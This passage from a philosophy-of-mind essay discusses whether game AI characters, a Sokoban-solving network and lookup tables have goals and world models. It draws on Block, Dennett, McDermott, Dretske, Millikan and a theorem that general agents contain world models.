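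Dennett's position withstands the lookup-table objection better than it may seem, because his claim that rich behaviour constrains inner organisation is about systems that can exist. A table that matched the soldier's behaviour would quickly become impractically large. The soldier's planner describes the world in 17 slots. If each slot had five possible values, there would be 5¹⁷, or about 760 billion, situations, and the table would need an entry for every one of them under every goal. To respond to corrected records as well, it would need a separate section for each possible combination of records. If each of the 36 actions could change any one of the 17 slots, that would make 17³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁴⁴, sections, whereas the planner covers the same cases with 36 short descriptions.

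The same reasoning applies to the Sokoban network. In a single level without inner walls, four boxes and a worker can be arranged on 64 squares in about 38 million ways, few enough to store in a table. But the walls alone can be arranged in up to 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, even if few of these make good puzzles. A network that solves nearly all the levels it wasn't trained on can't be relying on such a table.

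McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, raises another objection to the example. Block's programmers think up all the answers themselves, which makes it easy to credit the intelligence to them rather than to the table. But automatic rules could also generate a table from a program that models a human mind, by replacing calculation with storage, without a clever team to write the answers. McDermott argues that this table would be an optimised version of the program, and that anyone who grants the program mental states should grant them to the table too.

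This works only as far as the conversion preserves the program's responses. It doesn't cover the open-door rule, which matches Program B only until the goal changes. The eight-entry table still responds to both kinds of change, so McDermott has a better case there. Block and Dennett would still disagree about whether the table has a goal in the full sense. For anything as complicated as a soldier, settling that disagreement would require a machine that nobody could build.

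### What a general agent must contain

In hand-written programs, the features come apart because a programmer can add one and leave out another. They may be harder to separate in a system that is good at many things. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of what its actions do. Their theorem has these conditions:

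- The environment has a finite number of states, every state can be reached from every other, and the effects of actions don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions, and doesn't choose at random.
- It takes a goal as input, and the goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

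Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If an action works 75% of the time and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the highest possible success rate, the error is at most 0.065 for sequences of 101 subgoals and 0.02 for sequences of 1,001.

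The method is to give the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. Suppose a kick opens a door 75% of the time, and the door closes again afterwards. The agent can press a red or a blue button before kicking the door 20 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
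|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 79% | Blue |
| 14 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 15 | 59% | 41% | Red |
| 16 | 77% | 23% | Red |

An agent that always picks the better option switches from blue to red between 14 and 15. From this, the experimenter, who knows nothing about the door, can conclude that a kick works roughly 14.5 times in 20, or about 73% of the time. The error in this estimate shrinks as the number of kicks, *n*, grows.

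The method fails for an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. If only kicking opens the door, such an agent will kick whether a kick works 75% of the time or 5%, so we can't infer the probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove this in general by constructing a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the probabilities are. So a Sim or a ghost could have worked without an outcome model, as the rewritten ghost does.

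Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's last condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided *δ* is below one half, and to environments that agents can't fully see. It also shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough.

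An agent can "contain" a model in this sense without storing it separately. The theorem holds for any agent that meets the conditions, including a gigantic table listing the best action for every situation and goal. An experimenter could work out the door's probability from the table by finding the value of *k* at which "blue" changes to "red". But the table would have no separate record of what a kick does that a programmer could correct with one edit. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

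The theorem therefore offers only limited support for Davoody Beni's proposal. It gives a reason to expect any capable general agent to have information about outcomes, but not necessarily in the form the soldier has it. We can also infer little from it about stored goals, because it assumes that somebody supplies the goals from outside. The Sokoban network, which has only ever had one goal, does not meet the theorem's conditions.

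### Whose goal it is

Somebody at Monolith typed the condition "target dead" into the soldier's program. One might say that the goal belongs to Monolith and that the soldier merely carries it out. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a principled reason for this view. As Butlin sets it out, an output is an action only if three conditions hold:

1. The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
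2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that pecks at pellets of various colours may find that the red ones taste good. Its visual system has a state that correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs. On Dretske's account, this learning makes the state a representation of red pellets and the pecking an action. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold rooms, but an engineer connected that state to the heating, so the thermostat does not act. The soldier does not act either, because engineers made all its connections.

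Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why the connection must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin first answers that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this answer is unsatisfying, and adds that agents arguably need some independence from what their designers knew. His own objection is that Dretske's conditions admit too many systems. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" because one of its internal patterns correlates with pictures of pandas, so it meets all three conditions, although it pursues no goal. Butlin therefore also requires instrumental behaviour.

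Ruth Millikan's account also depends on history, but on the selection of earlier states of the same kind rather than the system's own learning. If game studios keep reusing code for aggressive soldiers because players enjoy fighting them, then the purpose of the soldiers' goal state "target dead" may be to entertain the player rather than to kill them.

A copied network raises the same difficulty for Dretske as the accidental copy of a person does for Millikan. If a technician copies the Sokoban network's weights into a new machine, the copy has learned nothing. On Dretske's conditions, only the original acts, though both will push the same boxes along the same routes. One could count the original's learning as part of the copy's history, but then it is hard to deny that a soldier's history includes its engineers' learning what reloading does.

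Block's essay suggests a better way to decide whether a solution belongs to a machine or its designers, which is to ask whether someone had already worked out that particular response. If engineers gave a machine general methods for solving problems, the solutions would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if it is largely their parents' work. A *Halo 2* marine that gets into the player's vehicle is carrying out Bungie's solution, because a developer chose that specific behavior. The *F.E.A.R.* character that fetched a pipe found its own way to reach a goal Monolith had given it, since the developers had not thought of that solution.

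A goal can also come from outside a system and still direct its choices. People did not choose to feel hunger, and an employee can work towards a target that a manager set. The soldier's goal came from Monolith, but nobody at Monolith takes part in the fight, so only the copy of the goal in the soldier's memory can direct its planner.

Trained systems show why it is risky to answer one question with the other. Training can produce unintended tendencies, such as GPT-OSS-20B's habit of picking up useless keys. Dung counts it as a mark of high autonomy when a system can develop goals its designer did not intend. In that sense, if the model does have a goal of getting keys, the goal is more its own than anything in the soldier's memory is the soldier's. But a goal can be unintended without being learned, like the misplaced target that Pinky steers towards when Pac-Man moves up.
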